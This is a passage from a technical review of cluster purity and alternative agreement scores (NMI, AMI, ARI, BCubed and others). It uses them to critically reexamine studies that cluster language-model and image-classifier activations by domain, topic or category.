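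They did this both on the full activations and after using principal component analysis (PCA) to keep only the 50 directions in which the points vary most. BERT and its relative RoBERTa learn by filling in hidden words, so their activation for a token can depend on the whole sentence. GPT-2 learns by predicting the next token, so its activation for a token depends only on that token and earlier ones. Aharoni and Goldberg put XLNet in the same group as GPT-2. Each cell lists the purity for 5, 10 and 15 clusters.

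| Model | With PCA | Without PCA |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.877, 0.880, 0.884 | 0.857, 0.851, 0.864 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.806, 0.890, 0.899 | 0.699, 0.811, 0.859 |
| GPT-2 | 0.703, 0.848, 0.826 | 0.378, 0.390, 0.415 |
| XLNet | 0.557, 0.682, 0.727 | 0.304, 0.330, 0.486 |
| word2vec | 0.537, 0.681, 0.734 | 0.459, 0.658, 0.763 |

BERT-base's purity of 0.877 with only five clusters means that its clusters nearly reproduce the five sources. In the run that Aharoni and Goldberg examined in detail, the Koran cluster was 99% pure, but the software cluster was only 76% pure. The software cluster included 597 sentences from other sources, 340 of them medical.

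The labels are only partly semantic, because each source has its own style and formatting as well as its own topics. More than half of the 597 stray sentences in the software cluster contained numbers. Of the 372 stray sentences in the subtitles cluster, 61% contained personal pronouns or question marks, compared with 40% of all sentences. Stray sentences were also short, averaging about 12 tokens, compared with 20.5 for the whole collection.

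Some of the errors are reasonable groupings by topic. One subtitle about keeping a virus in check was placed in the medical cluster, and another about the International Criminal Court was placed in the law cluster. Purity counts both as mistakes because each sentence is labeled by its source. Aharoni and Goldberg take such cases as evidence that the source is too crude a definition of a domain.

### What does the ranking of models measure?

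The order of the models in the table depends on the preparation, so it should not be read as a ranking of how well they represent domains. With PCA and five clusters, GPT-2 has a higher purity than word2vec, 0.703 to 0.537. Without PCA, word2vec is higher, 0.459 to 0.378, and with 15 clusters its lead grows to 0.763 against 0.415.

PCA only discards directions, so GPT-2's full activations must contain at least as much information about the source as the 50 directions that scored 0.703. The Gaussian mixture found other groups in the full activations. This may be partly because cluster shapes are hard to estimate in many dimensions. But BERT-base lost only 0.02 without PCA, so the number of dimensions can't be the whole explanation. The two kinds of model must also arrange their activations differently, as Aharoni and Goldberg suggest.

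The ranking of the models also depends on the number of clusters. BERT-base leads with five clusters and RoBERTa-large leads with 10 or 15, if both use PCA. As mentioned earlier, GPT-2's score falls from 0.848 to 0.826 between 10 and 15 clusters.

Aharoni and Goldberg attribute the lead of BERT and its relatives to their use of the whole sentence. That is plausible, but the models also differ in size and training text. Aharoni and Goldberg tested only the last layer, and they note that other layers might do better. The ranking therefore shows how easily a Gaussian mixture recovers the sources from averaged last-layer activations prepared in a particular way. That is useful to someone who plans to sort text this way, but it is weak evidence about which model represents the sources best.

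### A random baseline below the floor

For comparison, Aharoni and Goldberg also assigned sentences to clusters at random. They report a purity of 0.151 for 5 clusters, 0.168 for 10 and 0.178 for 15. These values can't come from the formula they describe, because with five equal domains purity can't be lower than 0.20.

The correct baseline is a little above the floor. Five random clusters each have about 400 sentences from each domain, and the largest of the five domain counts in a cluster is typically about 421. Purity is then about 5 × 421 / 10,000, or 0.21. The same calculation gives 0.216 for 10 clusters and 0.219 for 15.

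The paper doesn't explain the low values, and the obvious explanations don't work. Unequal domain sizes would have raised the lowest possible purity. A one-to-one matching of five clusters with five domains can't score below 0.20, because it picks the best of all possible pairings and their average score is 0.20. With ten clusters, a one-to-one matching would score only about 0.11, whereas the reported baseline rises. A calculation that skipped some sentences but still divided by all 10,000 could produce values this low, but nothing in the paper suggests this happened.

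The problem doesn't seem to affect the scores for the models. In the detailed BERT-base run, the five largest counts (1,927, 1,767, 1,918, 1,413 and 1,726) add up to 8,751, which gives a purity of 0.875, close to the reported average of 0.877 over five runs. The correction matters more for the weakest method in the comparison, LDA, a topic model based on word counts. Its purity of 0.243 with five clusters is about 0.03 above chance, rather than the 0.09 it appears to be in the paper.

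### Clusters in translation networks

Del, Korotkova and Fishel looked for the same kind of clusters in networks trained to translate, in *Translation Transformers Rediscover Inherent Data Domains* (2021). They trained one network from English to Estonian and another from German to English, each on about two million sentence pairs. The sentences came in similar amounts from four sources: European Parliament speeches, medical documents, subtitles and European Union law. As in the previous experiment, the labels mix topic with style.

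Del and colleagues averaged the token activations at each layer and always ran k-means with four clusters, so the scores for different layers are comparable. They did the same with XLM-R, a general language model trained on about 100 languages. In the English–Estonian network, all six layers that read the input sentence had higher purity than XLM-R. The network's clusters matched the sources of the text slightly better after one pass through the training data than after sixty. They suggest that the network quickly learns the typical words of each source and later moves towards more abstract representations.

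The translation networks had trained on text from these four sources, which may explain why their purity was higher than XLM-R's. The comparison therefore doesn't show that translation is a better training task for separating domains.

Del and colleagues align clusters and domains "by the highest overlap", which could mean either ordinary purity or one-to-one matching. With four clusters and four equal domains, the two scores are identical whenever purity is above 0.75. If a domain had no cluster assigned to it, all of its sentences would count as errors and purity could be at most 0.75, so above that value each domain must have exactly one cluster. The ambiguity affects only scores of 0.75 or lower, which could understate purity if the researchers used one-to-one matching.

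Neither score can fall below 0.25, so one of the paper's claims can't be right. Del and colleagues describe the performance of the translation network's early layers as about 3.5 times higher than XLM-R's. That would require a score of at least 0.875, but the highest sentence score in their results table is 0.726, about 1.4 times XLM-R's 0.529 on the same data.

Clustering whole documents instead of single sentences raised the translation network's purity from 0.707 to 0.991 on the English–Estonian test data. This method averages the sentence vectors in each document, clusters the averages, and gives every sentence its document's cluster. The network and layer were the same, so the increase came only from the change in what was clustered. Single sentences vary in ways that have little to do with their source, and k-means often used one of its four clusters for sentences of about four tokens.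 Averaging over a document removes much of this variation, but it also leaves far fewer independent points, which raises the purity expected by chance.

### Do purer clusters work better in practice?

Del and colleagues also tested whether the clusters were useful. They trained a separate copy of the translation network further on each cluster, then translated each new sentence with the copy for its cluster. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a human one. The table shows the purity of the training clusters and the average BLEU over the four sources.

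| Groups used for further training | German–English purity | BLEU | English–Estonian purity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | about 0.25 | 46.05 | about 0.25 | 35.28 |
| XLM-R, sentences | 0.440 | 46.43 | 0.535 | 36.48 |
| Translation network, sentences | 0.663 | 46.43 | 0.672 | 36.23 |
| XLM-R, documents | 0.976 | 47.05 | 0.858 | 33.73 |
| Translation network, documents | 0.992 | 47.23 | 0.996 | 36.58 |
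| True sources | 1 | 47.03 | 1 | 36.53 |

For German–English sentences, the translation network's clusters were purer by 0.22 but did not improve translation. For English–Estonian, the purer sentence clusters did slightly worse. The clusters closest to the true sources gave the best averages, but only by a small margin.

The worst result in the table comes from clusters with a fairly high purity of 0.858 on the training data. Most of the medical test documents were assigned to a cluster whose training text was mainly parliamentary speeches, so the copy of the network trained on that cluster translated them. BLEU on medical text fell to 39.2, compared with 47.8 for the original network. Purity on the test data was lower, at 0.701, but the training purity did not indicate the problem.

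Sam and colleagues, whose unweighted purity score came up earlier, asked a similar question about choosing training text for language models. They used the Pile, a large collection of text from sources such as Wikipedia, computer code and medical papers, and again treated each text's source as its label. They compared BERT, two other models designed to represent texts as vectors, and a small language model they had trained on the Pile. They took two kinds of vector from the small model. One was the average of its last-layer activations, and the other was the average of the tokens' input vectors, which ignores order and context.

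The small language model's embeddings had the highest purity, and Gecko, a model built for search, came third. This implies that the plain token averages were in the top two, so a list of the words in a text may be enough to identify its source. As with the translation networks, the model that scored best had trained on the collection being clustered.

Cluster sizes were similar for all models, so the ranking is fair in that respect. The absolute scores are harder to interpret because the clusters were small, and small clusters have considerable purity by chance. The scores are averages over 50 million clusters, and the Pile contains roughly 800 million text segments of the kind that were clustered, so the clusters must average no more than about 16 segments each.

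They also used each kind of vector to choose a varied fifth of the Pile, then trained a larger language model on the selection. The model's average score over 23 tasks was 53.8 when the text was chosen with the small model's last-layer activations, 53.3 with Gecko, 53.1 with the token averages and 51.9 when it was chosen at random. The three kinds of vector with the highest purity also gave the three best selections, though Gecko and the token averages ranked in the opposite order and BERT was less than 0.1 behind third place. Gecko did poorly, despite its high purity, on another test of whether texts in a cluster are similarly hard for a language model to predict.

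### Purity from layer to layer

Purity peaked in the last layer of every image classifier described earlier, but two recent studies of language models give less consistent results. *LACE* (Tathe, 2026), a paper on networks that grow during training, includes a side analysis that clusters the activations of GPT-2's 12 layers. The 600 texts used were labeled as scientific writing, news or dialogue, categories that differ in style as much as in meaning.

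Tathe averaged the activations for each text and reduced them to 32 dimensions with PCA. Purity was high in the early layers, fell to 0.67 in the middle ones and recovered in the later ones. Tathe interprets this to mean that the early layers separate texts by vocabulary, the middle ones mix information across tokens, and the later ones separate texts by meaning.

A simpler explanation for the curve may be that the number of clusters differs between layers. The clustering method used a threshold of 0.15 on cosine distance instead of a fixed number of clusters. In methods of this kind, a point too far from every existing centre starts a new cluster, so layers with more widely spread activations get more clusters. The curve should therefore be read alongside the cluster counts that Tathe prints beside each layer's plot.

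The low point of 0.67 is also the highest possible purity for two clusters and three equal categories. If the middle layers formed only two clusters, they could have scored 0.67 by separating one kind of text perfectly and merging the other two. In the early layers, many small clusters could have inflated the score. Randomly dividing 600 texts into three equal clusters gives a purity of about 0.36, but dividing them into a hundred gives 0.54.

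In *Improving Topic Modeling by Distilling Soft Labels from Language Models*, Li, Abaskohi and colleagues (2026) did keep the cluster counts equal. They studied a small version of ERNIE, Baidu's language model, using posts from 20 internet newsgroups on subjects such as medicine and politics. Each post's label was its newsgroup, which is closer to a topic than the sources used as labels in the other studies. The researchers asked ERNIE for a one-word theme for each post and recorded the model's activation at the end of the request. They then trained a topic model, a separate network that describes each post as a mixture of a set number of topics, and assigned each post to its most probable topic.

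The reported purity was 0.501 for the sixth layer, 0.512 for the twelfth and 0.520 for the last. Each figure averages 20 runs, five each with 25, 50, 75 and 100 topics. Activations from a separate model built to represent texts gave 0.513.

These figures are not global purity. Li and colleagues match each newsgroup with the topic that has the highest F1 score for it, then average the scores, weighted by the size of the newsgroup:

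score = sum over all categories C of (|C| / N) × (largest F1 of C and Q over all clusters Q)

F1 of C and Q = 2|Q ∩ C| / (|Q| + |C|)

The score penalises fragmentation heavily. If each of 20 equally sized newsgroups is divided evenly among five topics, with no mixing, global purity is 1, but the best F1 for every newsgroup is (2 × 0.2) / (0.2 + 1), or 0.33. A score near 0.5, averaged over as many as 100 topics, can therefore occur even when topic purity is much higher.

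The rise from 0.501 to 0.520 is also weak evidence that the last layer represents topics better. Li and colleagues trained the topic model to reproduce ERNIE's probabilities for the next word, which ERNIE calculates directly from its last layer. That gives the last layer an advantage unrelated to the newsgroups. Changing the training objective also had a much larger effect than changing the layer. The score fell by 0.088 when the researchers trained the topic model on the more standard task of reproducing the words in each post.

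### Sparse autoencoder features

The points in a purity calculation can be a network's learned features instead of texts. In *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026) clustered features from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few learned features. The autoencoder had learned 24,576 features from the sixth layer of the smallest version of GPT-2, and the researchers selected 2,048 of them to cluster.

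For each feature, they collected the tokens that appeared most often near its strong activations and labelled the feature by whether most of those tokens were symbols, letters, numbers or a mixture, so the labels were not semantic. They then compared three ways of measuring how similar two features are, using ten k-means clusters each time. The first compares graphs of which tokens occur together near a feature's activations, the second compares the directions that the features add to the rewritten activation, and the third compares counts of nearby tokens.

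| Similarity measure | Purity | Rescaled purity |
|---|---|---|
| Token graphs | 0.760 | 0.02 |
| Feature directions | 0.754 | 0 |
| Token counts | 0.854 | 0.41 |

The rescaled column treats 0.754 as the majority floor. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues don't call it that, but their other results show that it is. In one variant of the graph method, symbols were the most common type in all ten clusters, so purity equals the share of all features labelled "symbols". Purity was again 0.754, so about 75% of the features have that label. The high share probably reflects the test text, which included a lot of computer code, web addresses and mathematical expressions.

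Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues emphasise that the graphs produced a cluster consisting mainly of letter features, while the feature directions produced none. They report an "alphabetic purity" of 0.516 for the graphs and 0.000 for the directions. Of the cluster's 161 features, 83 have the letter label. Their counts imply that about 71 of the others have the symbol label, so the graph method's whole advantage in purity comes from a difference of about 12 features out of 2,048.

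The token counts have a much clearer lead, partly because the researchers derived both the counts and the labels from the tokens near each feature's activations. The feature directions don't have this advantage. Their clusters had almost nothing in common with the graph clusters, with an agreement of 0.002 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The two sets of clusters have nearly equal purity only because both are close to the minimum.

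## What do other measures of agreement add?

Most other measures penalise a partition for spreading a category over several clusters, but purity does not. Some also depend on which categories the misplaced points belong to, and some subtract the agreement expected by chance. These measures can rank two partitions differently from purity and from each other.

### Information shared by clusters and categories

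Entropy measures how uncertain we are about a point's category before we know its cluster:

H(categories) = −(sum over all categories C of (|C| / N) × log(|C| / N))

H(clusters) is the same sum over clusters. Mutual information, I, is the part of the uncertainty about the category that disappears once we know the cluster:

I = sum over all Q and C of (|Q ∩ C| / N) × log(N × |Q ∩ C| / (|Q| × |C|))

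Three common scores divide I by different entropies:

homogeneity = I / H(categories)

completeness = I / H(clusters)

normalised mutual information (NMI) = 2I / (H(categories) + H(clusters))

Homogeneity is 1 when no cluster mixes categories, and completeness is 1 when every category stays in one cluster. NMI is the harmonic mean of the two, so it equals Rosenberg and Hirschberg's V-measure with equal weights. Homogeneity resembles purity but uses the count of every category in a cluster. If a cluster has 18 cars and eight other vehicles, homogeneity is higher when all eight are trucks than when four are trucks and four are buses.

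NMI is often much lower than purity. In the textbook example of 17 points described earlier, purity is 0.71, but Stanford NLP gives an NMI of 0.36. Knowing a point's cluster removes only 0.57 of the 1.52 bits of uncertainty about its category. The two scores are compatible because NMI is 0 when clusters and categories are unrelated, whereas purity can't fall below 0.47 for these points.

Stanford NLP recommends NMI for comparing partitions with different numbers of clusters, because its denominator includes H(clusters), which grows as clusters are added. But NMI can still favor a partition with too many clusters. It is 0.38 for the 60 vehicles in three clusters and 0.42 when every vehicle has its own cluster, even though the second partition is useless.

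Adjusted mutual information (AMI) removes this advantage. It subtracts E, the average mutual information of random partitions with the same cluster and category sizes:

AMI = (I − E) / ((H(categories) + H(clusters)) / 2 − E)

With one vehicle per cluster, every random assignment has the same mutual information, so I equals E and AMI is 0.

### Counting pairs, neighbours and matches

The Rand index is the share of all pairs of points on which the clusters and categories agree, either by putting both points together or by keeping them apart. In the textbook example it is 0.68, but 72 of the 92 agreements are pairs that both groupings keep apart, and that kind of agreement is easy to achieve with several clusters.

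The adjusted Rand index (ARI) corrects for this. Let T be the number of pairs, A the number in the same cluster, B the number in the same category, and P the number in both. By chance we would expect AB/T pairs to be in both, so

ARI = (P − AB/T) / ((A + B)/2 − AB/T)

For the 60 vehicles, T is 1,770, A is 622, B is 570 and P is 356. The expected value of P is about 200, which gives an ARI of 0.39, compared with 0.24 in the textbook example.

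BCubed, mentioned earlier in connection with class imbalance, works point by point. Its two parts are

precision = (1/N) × sum over all Q and C of |Q ∩ C|² / |Q|

recall = (1/N) × sum over all Q and C of |Q ∩ C|² / |C|

Precision falls when clusters mix categories, and recall falls when categories are split across clusters. Unlike inverse purity, recall depends on all the fragments of a category.

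The next table gives these scores for four partitions of the 60 vehicles. The "even split" divides the car cluster into two parts, both mostly cars. The "truck split" separates that cluster's six trucks from its cars and buses. BCubed F is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and matched accuracy allows each category only one cluster.

| Score | Three clusters | Even split | Truck split | One vehicle per cluster |
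|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Homogeneity | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Completeness | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| NMI | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| AMI | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0 |
| ARI | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0 |
| BCubed F | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Matched accuracy | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.05 |

Purity ranks the single-vehicle clusters first and NMI ranks them second, but AMI, ARI, BCubed F and matched accuracy rank them last. Purity and homogeneity are nearly the same for the even split as for the original, while the other scores are lower. The truck split improves every score except matched accuracy, which matches only one cluster to each category.

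### Four conditions for a good score

Researchers in text clustering have proposed four conditions that a score should meet. Each condition describes two partitions and specifies which one should score higher.

- **Homogeneity:** splitting a cluster that mixes two categories into its two pure parts should raise the score.
- **Completeness:** merging two clusters that contain only one and the same category should raise the score.
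- **Rag bag:** a stray point should do less harm in a cluster that is already a jumble than in a clean one.
- **Size versus quantity:** removing one point from a large category should cost less than breaking up many small categories.

Purity meets only the homogeneity condition. It doesn't change when two pure car clusters merge, and it counts a stray point as one error whichever cluster the point lands in. It also stays at 1 when pure clusters of any size are split.

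Suppose one cluster has four cars, another has four objects from four different categories, and a lone bicycle must be added to one of them. BCubed precision is 4.4/9, or 0.49, if the bicycle joins the cars, and 5/9, or 0.56, if it joins the mixed cluster. BCubed therefore scores the second option higher, as the rag bag condition requires. Entropy scores don't meet this condition, because the penalty for adding a new category to a cluster depends only on the cluster's size.

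Pair counts fail the last condition. Removing one point from a category of five breaks four pairs, and so does splitting four categories of two points each. Summed over points, BCubed recall falls by 1.6 in the first case and by 4 in the second. BCubed, with precision and recall combined, was the only measure the researchers examined that met all four conditions.

The researchers checked the conditions against people's judgement by showing eight volunteers pairs of groupings of news headlines. Each volunteer judged five pairs per condition, and at most one of the 40 judgements for each condition went against it. This is good support for using the conditions to sort news, but weaker support for using them on activations, where an analyst may have no reason to want a rag bag or may want a category to split.

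### Chance and disagreement between scores

The four conditions do not cover agreement by chance. BCubed F is 0.50 if all 60 vehicles are in one cluster and 0.10 if each vehicle has its own cluster, though neither partition gives any information about the categories.

*Systematic Analysis of Cluster Similarity Indices* (Gösgens, Tikhonov and Prokhorenkova, 2019) adds the requirement of a constant baseline, meaning that random partitions should have the same average score whatever their cluster sizes. It also requires monotonicity, which strengthens the homogeneity and completeness conditions. A score must rise whenever a cluster splits without separating members of a category, or when two clusters that contain only members of the same category merge. Purity satisfies neither requirement. NMI and BCubed are monotonic but have no constant baseline, while AMI and ARI satisfy both requirements.

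Gösgens and colleagues nevertheless leave ARI out of their final recommendations, because two less common pair-counting scores have all its advantages and two more. Both scores have a fixed lowest value, reached only when the two groupings disagree on every pair, and both always fall when the number of disagreeing pairs grows, whereas ARI can rise. One of the scores is the ordinary correlation between two lists of zeros and ones. The first list records whether each pair of points shares a cluster, and the second records whether it shares a category. For the 60 vehicles, this correlation is 0.39, the same as ARI to two decimals.

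The choice of score often matters in practice. Gösgens and colleagues ran eight clustering algorithms on 16 datasets and compared how different scores ranked each pair of algorithms. NMI and ARI gave opposite rankings in 15.7% of cases. Scores also differed on which of two algorithms was better at grouping articles in a large news service, and the researchers settled the question with an experiment on the service's users.

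The main difference between AMI and ARI is that ARI gives large clusters more weight, because it counts pairs of items. An analyst who cares about rare concepts therefore has a reason to choose AMI.

### When category sizes reverse a bias

Unbalanced categories can affect other scores less obviously than they affect purity through its majority floor. Lei, Bezdek and colleagues (2016), in *Ground Truth Bias in External Cluster Validity Indices*, compared random partitions of 100,000 points with five random categories. As they added clusters, the plain Rand index rose when the categories were about equally common but fell when one category had 80% of the points.

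The reason is simple to derive. Let s be the chance that two random points share a category, which is the sum of the squared category shares. With K equal clusters, two points share a cluster with probability 1/K. If clusters and categories are unrelated,

expected Rand index = (1 − s) + (2s − 1)/K

The expected index rises with K when s is below one half, because 2s − 1 is then negative, and falls with K when s is above one half. With five equal categories, s is 0.2, and the expected index rises from 0.50 with two clusters to 0.76 with 15. With one category at 80% and four at 5% each, s is 0.65, and the expected index falls from 0.50 to 0.37 over the same range. An analyst who used the Rand index to choose the number of clusters would favor many clusters for the first set of labels and few for the second, although the clusters are random in both cases.

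ARI has no such bias when the whole partition is random. But Lei and colleagues found one when one cluster exactly matched a category holding 20% of the points and the remaining points were divided at random. With five equal categories, the formula gives an ARI of about 0.21 for two clusters and 0.27 for 15. If one of the other categories has 40% of the points, ARI instead falls from 0.28 to 0.23. So even though ARI corrects for chance, it isn't fully comparable between different numbers of clusters. Network activations could plausibly show this pattern, with one distinctive category clearly separate and the others mixed.

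### Normalised clustering accuracy

Gagolewski (2024), in *Normalised Clustering Accuracy*, argues that the standard scores are hard to interpret and behave badly in the worst cases. In his view, a good score should be exactly 0 for two worthless results, putting all points in one cluster and spreading every category evenly over all the clusters. ARI is 0 for the first but slightly negative for the second, by an amount that depends on the number of points. One of his reviewers, however, found it useful for a score to show that a result was worse than average.

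Gagolewski also objects that the standard scores can fall when a partition improves. He generated 10,000 tables of counts in which every category had an obvious matching cluster, then moved one misplaced point to the correct cluster. NMI, AMI and ARI all fell in some cases. They are still monotonic in Gösgens and colleagues' sense, because that definition of an improvement excludes changes that break up a correct pair. Moving a stray car out of the bus cluster separates it from any other cars there.

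His alternative starts by matching each category C with a different cluster, M(C). It finds the share of each category in its matched cluster, chooses the matching with the highest total, and rescales the result. With J categories,

normalised clustering accuracy = (sum over all C of |M(C) ∩ C| / |C| − 1) / (J − 1)

For the 60 vehicles, the shares are 0.90, 0.85 and 0.50, so normalised clustering accuracy is (2.25 − 1)/2 = 0.625. Rescaled purity, or Goodman and Kruskal's lambda, has the same value because the categories are the same size and each is the most common category in one cluster. After the even split, lambda stays at 0.625 but normalised clustering accuracy falls to 0.425.

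Normalised clustering accuracy gives each category the same weight, so it can detect a concentration of bicycles that purity misses in the earlier example of 900 vehicles and 100 bicycles. Three of the partitions in that example had a purity of 0.900 and a lambda of 0. Their normalised clustering accuracy is 0 for the single cluster, 0.06 for the even mix and 0.62 for the partition with 95 of the bicycles in one cluster.

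Gagolewski rejects purity because it doesn't guarantee every category a cluster of its own. He also shows that the choice of score can change a ranking substantially. Across 64 benchmark datasets, hierarchical clustering by nearest points came third of ten algorithms on median NMI but last on his own score, normalised clustering accuracy. That score isn't corrected for chance, so it needs a shuffled baseline when clusters are small. It also counts every extra cluster of a category as an error, so it is poorly suited to finding subtypes.

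### The case for keeping purity

A purity of 0.75 means that three quarters of the points match their cluster's name. Stanford NLP calls the measure "simple and transparent", and readers can check it from a table of counts. An ARI of 0.39 is a position on a scale between chance and perfect agreement, so it has no such direct meaning.

Purity also doesn't penalize splitting a category into smaller groups, which a good representation might do. Suppose a layer separates cars, buses and trucks perfectly, but puts ten near cars in one cluster and ten distant cars in another. Purity is 1, but NMI is 0.90, ARI is 0.86 and matched accuracy is 0.83. These three scores are lower because they are calculated as if the labels were a complete list of the groups that should exist, which the people who labelled the images rarely intended.

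Purity does not penalize splitting a category across clusters, even when the split is meaningless, so it helps to also report completeness or BCubed recall, which measure how much the categories have been split. The analyst then has to look at the clusters to see whether the parts of a category differ in anything other than their position.

### Scores that need no clusters

An analyst can also skip clustering and compare the activations with the labels directly. Neighbour agreement is the average share of a point's k nearest neighbours that have its category. Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, measured it in ResNet152, an image classifier, using 300 training images from each of 300 ImageNet categories. Chance agreement is about 0.003. With k set to 30, agreement was still only 0.10 at layer 142, then rose to 0.72 over the last few layers.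 Other classifiers of the same general type showed a similar late jump.

The choice of clustering algorithm or number of clusters can't explain this jump, and Doimo and colleagues found similar results for a wide range of k. Like purity, neighbour agreement tolerates fragmented categories, because it depends only on each point's nearest neighbours, so it can be high where cluster scores are low. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) found that about 40% of an image's 30 nearest neighbours shared its category in layers of a vision transformer where ARI was still low because the clusters mixed many categories.

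The silhouette score uses distances instead of ranks. For each point, a is the average distance to the other points in its group, and b is the average distance to the points in the nearest other group. The point's score is

(b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

and the overall score is the average over all points. People usually apply it to clusters, without labels. *How Much Structure Do LLMs Need?* (2026), which tests language models on describing groups of research papers, reports it beside ARI for this reason: ARI compares the groups with a reference grouping, and the silhouette measures how separate they are in meaning.

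The silhouette, computed with the categories as the groups, shows whether each category is compact and far from the others, which purity does not. But it gives low scores to categories with several separate parts. Suppose half the cars are at position 0 on a line, half are at 10, and all the buses are at 5. Splitting the points into three clusters, one at each position, gives a purity of 1, and every point's nearest neighbours share its category. But a car is on average about as far from other cars as from the buses, so its silhouette is about 0.

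### An adjusted index across language-model layers

In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2024), Doimo, Serra and colleagues used ARI to track how language models group exam questions. They took 9,181 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, with at most 200 questions per subject. At each layer, they recorded the activation of the prompt's last token. Their clustering algorithm finds dense regions of points and sets the number of clusters itself, so ARI's correction for chance is particularly useful.

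The models received either the question alone or the question after five solved examples. The table shows the highest adjusted Rand index (ARI) that any layer reached with five examples, and how many clusters in that layer had more than 80% of their points from one subject.

| Model | Highest ARI | Layer | Clusters over 80% pure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.82 | 4 | 75 of 77 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.72 | 7 | 53 of 69 |
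| Mistral 7B | 0.63 | 5 | 43 of 53 |

With the question alone, ARI stayed below 0.27 in all three. Doimo and colleagues conclude that examples help the models identify the subject earlier and more accurately. But part of the increase may come from repeated text. The set from which they took the examples has only five per subject, so if the examples matched the subject of the question, as is usual for this test, all the questions in a subject came after the same five texts. Early layers could then group the prompts by their shared wording. The lower scores without examples are better evidence of how the models group the questions themselves.

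Later layers grouped the prompts by answer letter instead, most clearly after further training on the task. In the further-trained Llama 3 8B, a few large clusters held over 70% of the questions, and the most common letter in these clusters accounted for more than 90% of their questions. This high purity describes only the questions inside those clusters. ARI, which also counts the rest, was only about 0.25.

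The best layer depends on what the labels describe. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) used k-means to group 1,049 words from classic psychology experiments, such as "robin" and "chair", into 34 clusters, the same as the number of categories. Across more than 40 models, AMI averaged about 0.45 for the input vectors and 0.55 at each model's best layer. They chose that layer by its score, so some of the gain could come from picking the highest of many values. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) applies a similar test to words in the prompt "This is a {word}." and reports AMI values from near 0 to about 0.5, which tend to rise with depth.

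The layer that best matches the categories can also change during training. Shani and colleagues tested 57 versions of the language model OLMo-7B saved during training. AMI rose from near 0 to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 training steps. It rose only slowly over the next 400,000, but the best-matching layer shifted from 29 to 23. Researchers who scored only layer 29 could have mistaken this shift for a loss of the categories.

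## When is high purity not evidence of learned structure?

Purity well above chance shows that points in the same cluster tend to share a category, but not that the network learned to group them. Obvious differences between the inputs, the design of the network, the clustering method or very broad categories can all produce a high score. A network may also have learned the groups without using them to produce its output. Testing each of these possibilities requires its own control experiment.

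### Categories that already differ in the input

Medical texts contain words that are rare in subtitles, so a method that only counts words can separate the two. A language model that only preserves this difference in vocabulary will also have high purity. Differences in text length, layout or photo background can also produce high purity.

The usual control is to cluster simple features of the inputs, using the same algorithm and number of clusters as for the activations. *Clustering Algorithms and RAG Enhancing Semi-Supervised Text Classification with Large LLMs* (2024) does this for Reuters news articles, using hierarchical clustering with 300 clusters. Homogeneity was 0.81 for word counts weighted towards words that few articles contain, and 0.83 for embeddings from a neural network built to represent texts. Someone who saw only the score for the embeddings might credit the network with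 a separation that word counts achieve almost as well.

Topic and vocabulary usually go together in news articles, so the two methods could reach similar scores for different reasons. The small gap between their scores therefore doesn't prove that the embeddings encode only vocabulary. To test whether they encode more, researchers need inputs in which wording and meaning conflict.

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 on items with three sentences each: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that repeats most of the original's words but changes the meaning. For example, the distractor for "People standing near a table with open pizza boxes" replaces "open" with "closed". A layer passes an item if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor.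 In both models, layers at every depth failed on some items. Failures were most common around the middle of the network and less common, but still present, in the last layers.

The same problem affects BERTScore, a tool that evaluates summaries by comparing a language model's token activations. On 64% of examples, a text that shared wording but wasn't a summary scored at least as high as the real summary. An analyst therefore can't assume that a deep layer groups texts by meaning.

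Sometimes each label's inputs all come from a different source. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Qwen3-14B 250 problems from each of three datasets, meant to represent deductive reasoning, inductive reasoning, and abductive reasoning, which looks for the best explanation of some observations. At layer 32 of 40, the activations formed three clearly separate groups, and a linear probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. But each type came from a single dataset, so the probe may only have identified the dataset. The abductive problems also had two answer options, while the others had four. Grouping the problems by number of options alone would give a purity of 500/750, or 0.67.

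Sahoo and colleagues then removed everything in the activations that a linear model could predict from the dataset, the number of options and the length of the response. Probe accuracy fell to chance, and they concluded that the separation came entirely from the format. This control can't support that conclusion, because each dataset has exactly one label. Removing what the dataset predicts also removes the average difference between the labels, so a linear probe would fail whatever had caused the separation. A better design would use several datasets for each type of reasoning and check whether datasets of the same type share clusters.

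A control with badly chosen features is too easy to beat. For example, moving a photograph sideways by a few pixels changes many of its pixel values, so clustering raw pixels may miss a shared background that a network detects easily. Covering the object and clustering the network's activations for the rest of the image is more informative. ResNet-18's activations still formed branches by category when researchers clustered only those at background positions.

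### Untrained networks

Networks with random weights can also form clusters. One cause is attention, the operation that passes information between tokens in transformers, the design behind most current language models. Attention moves each token's vector towards a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors. In the simplest version that mathematicians study, every vector has length 1, and token i moves towards

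sum over all tokens j of wᵢⱼ xⱼ

wᵢⱼ = exp(β xᵢ·xⱼ) / (sum over all tokens l of exp(β xᵢ·xₗ))

Here xᵢ·xⱼ is the cosine similarity of two tokens, and β controls how strongly the weights favour similar tokens. If β is 5 and token A has a similarity of 0.9 with B and 0 with C, A's weights are 0.62 for itself, 0.38 for B and 0.004 for C. A therefore moves towards B, and C has almost no effect on it. This makes A and B more similar, which increases the weight they give each other in the next layer.

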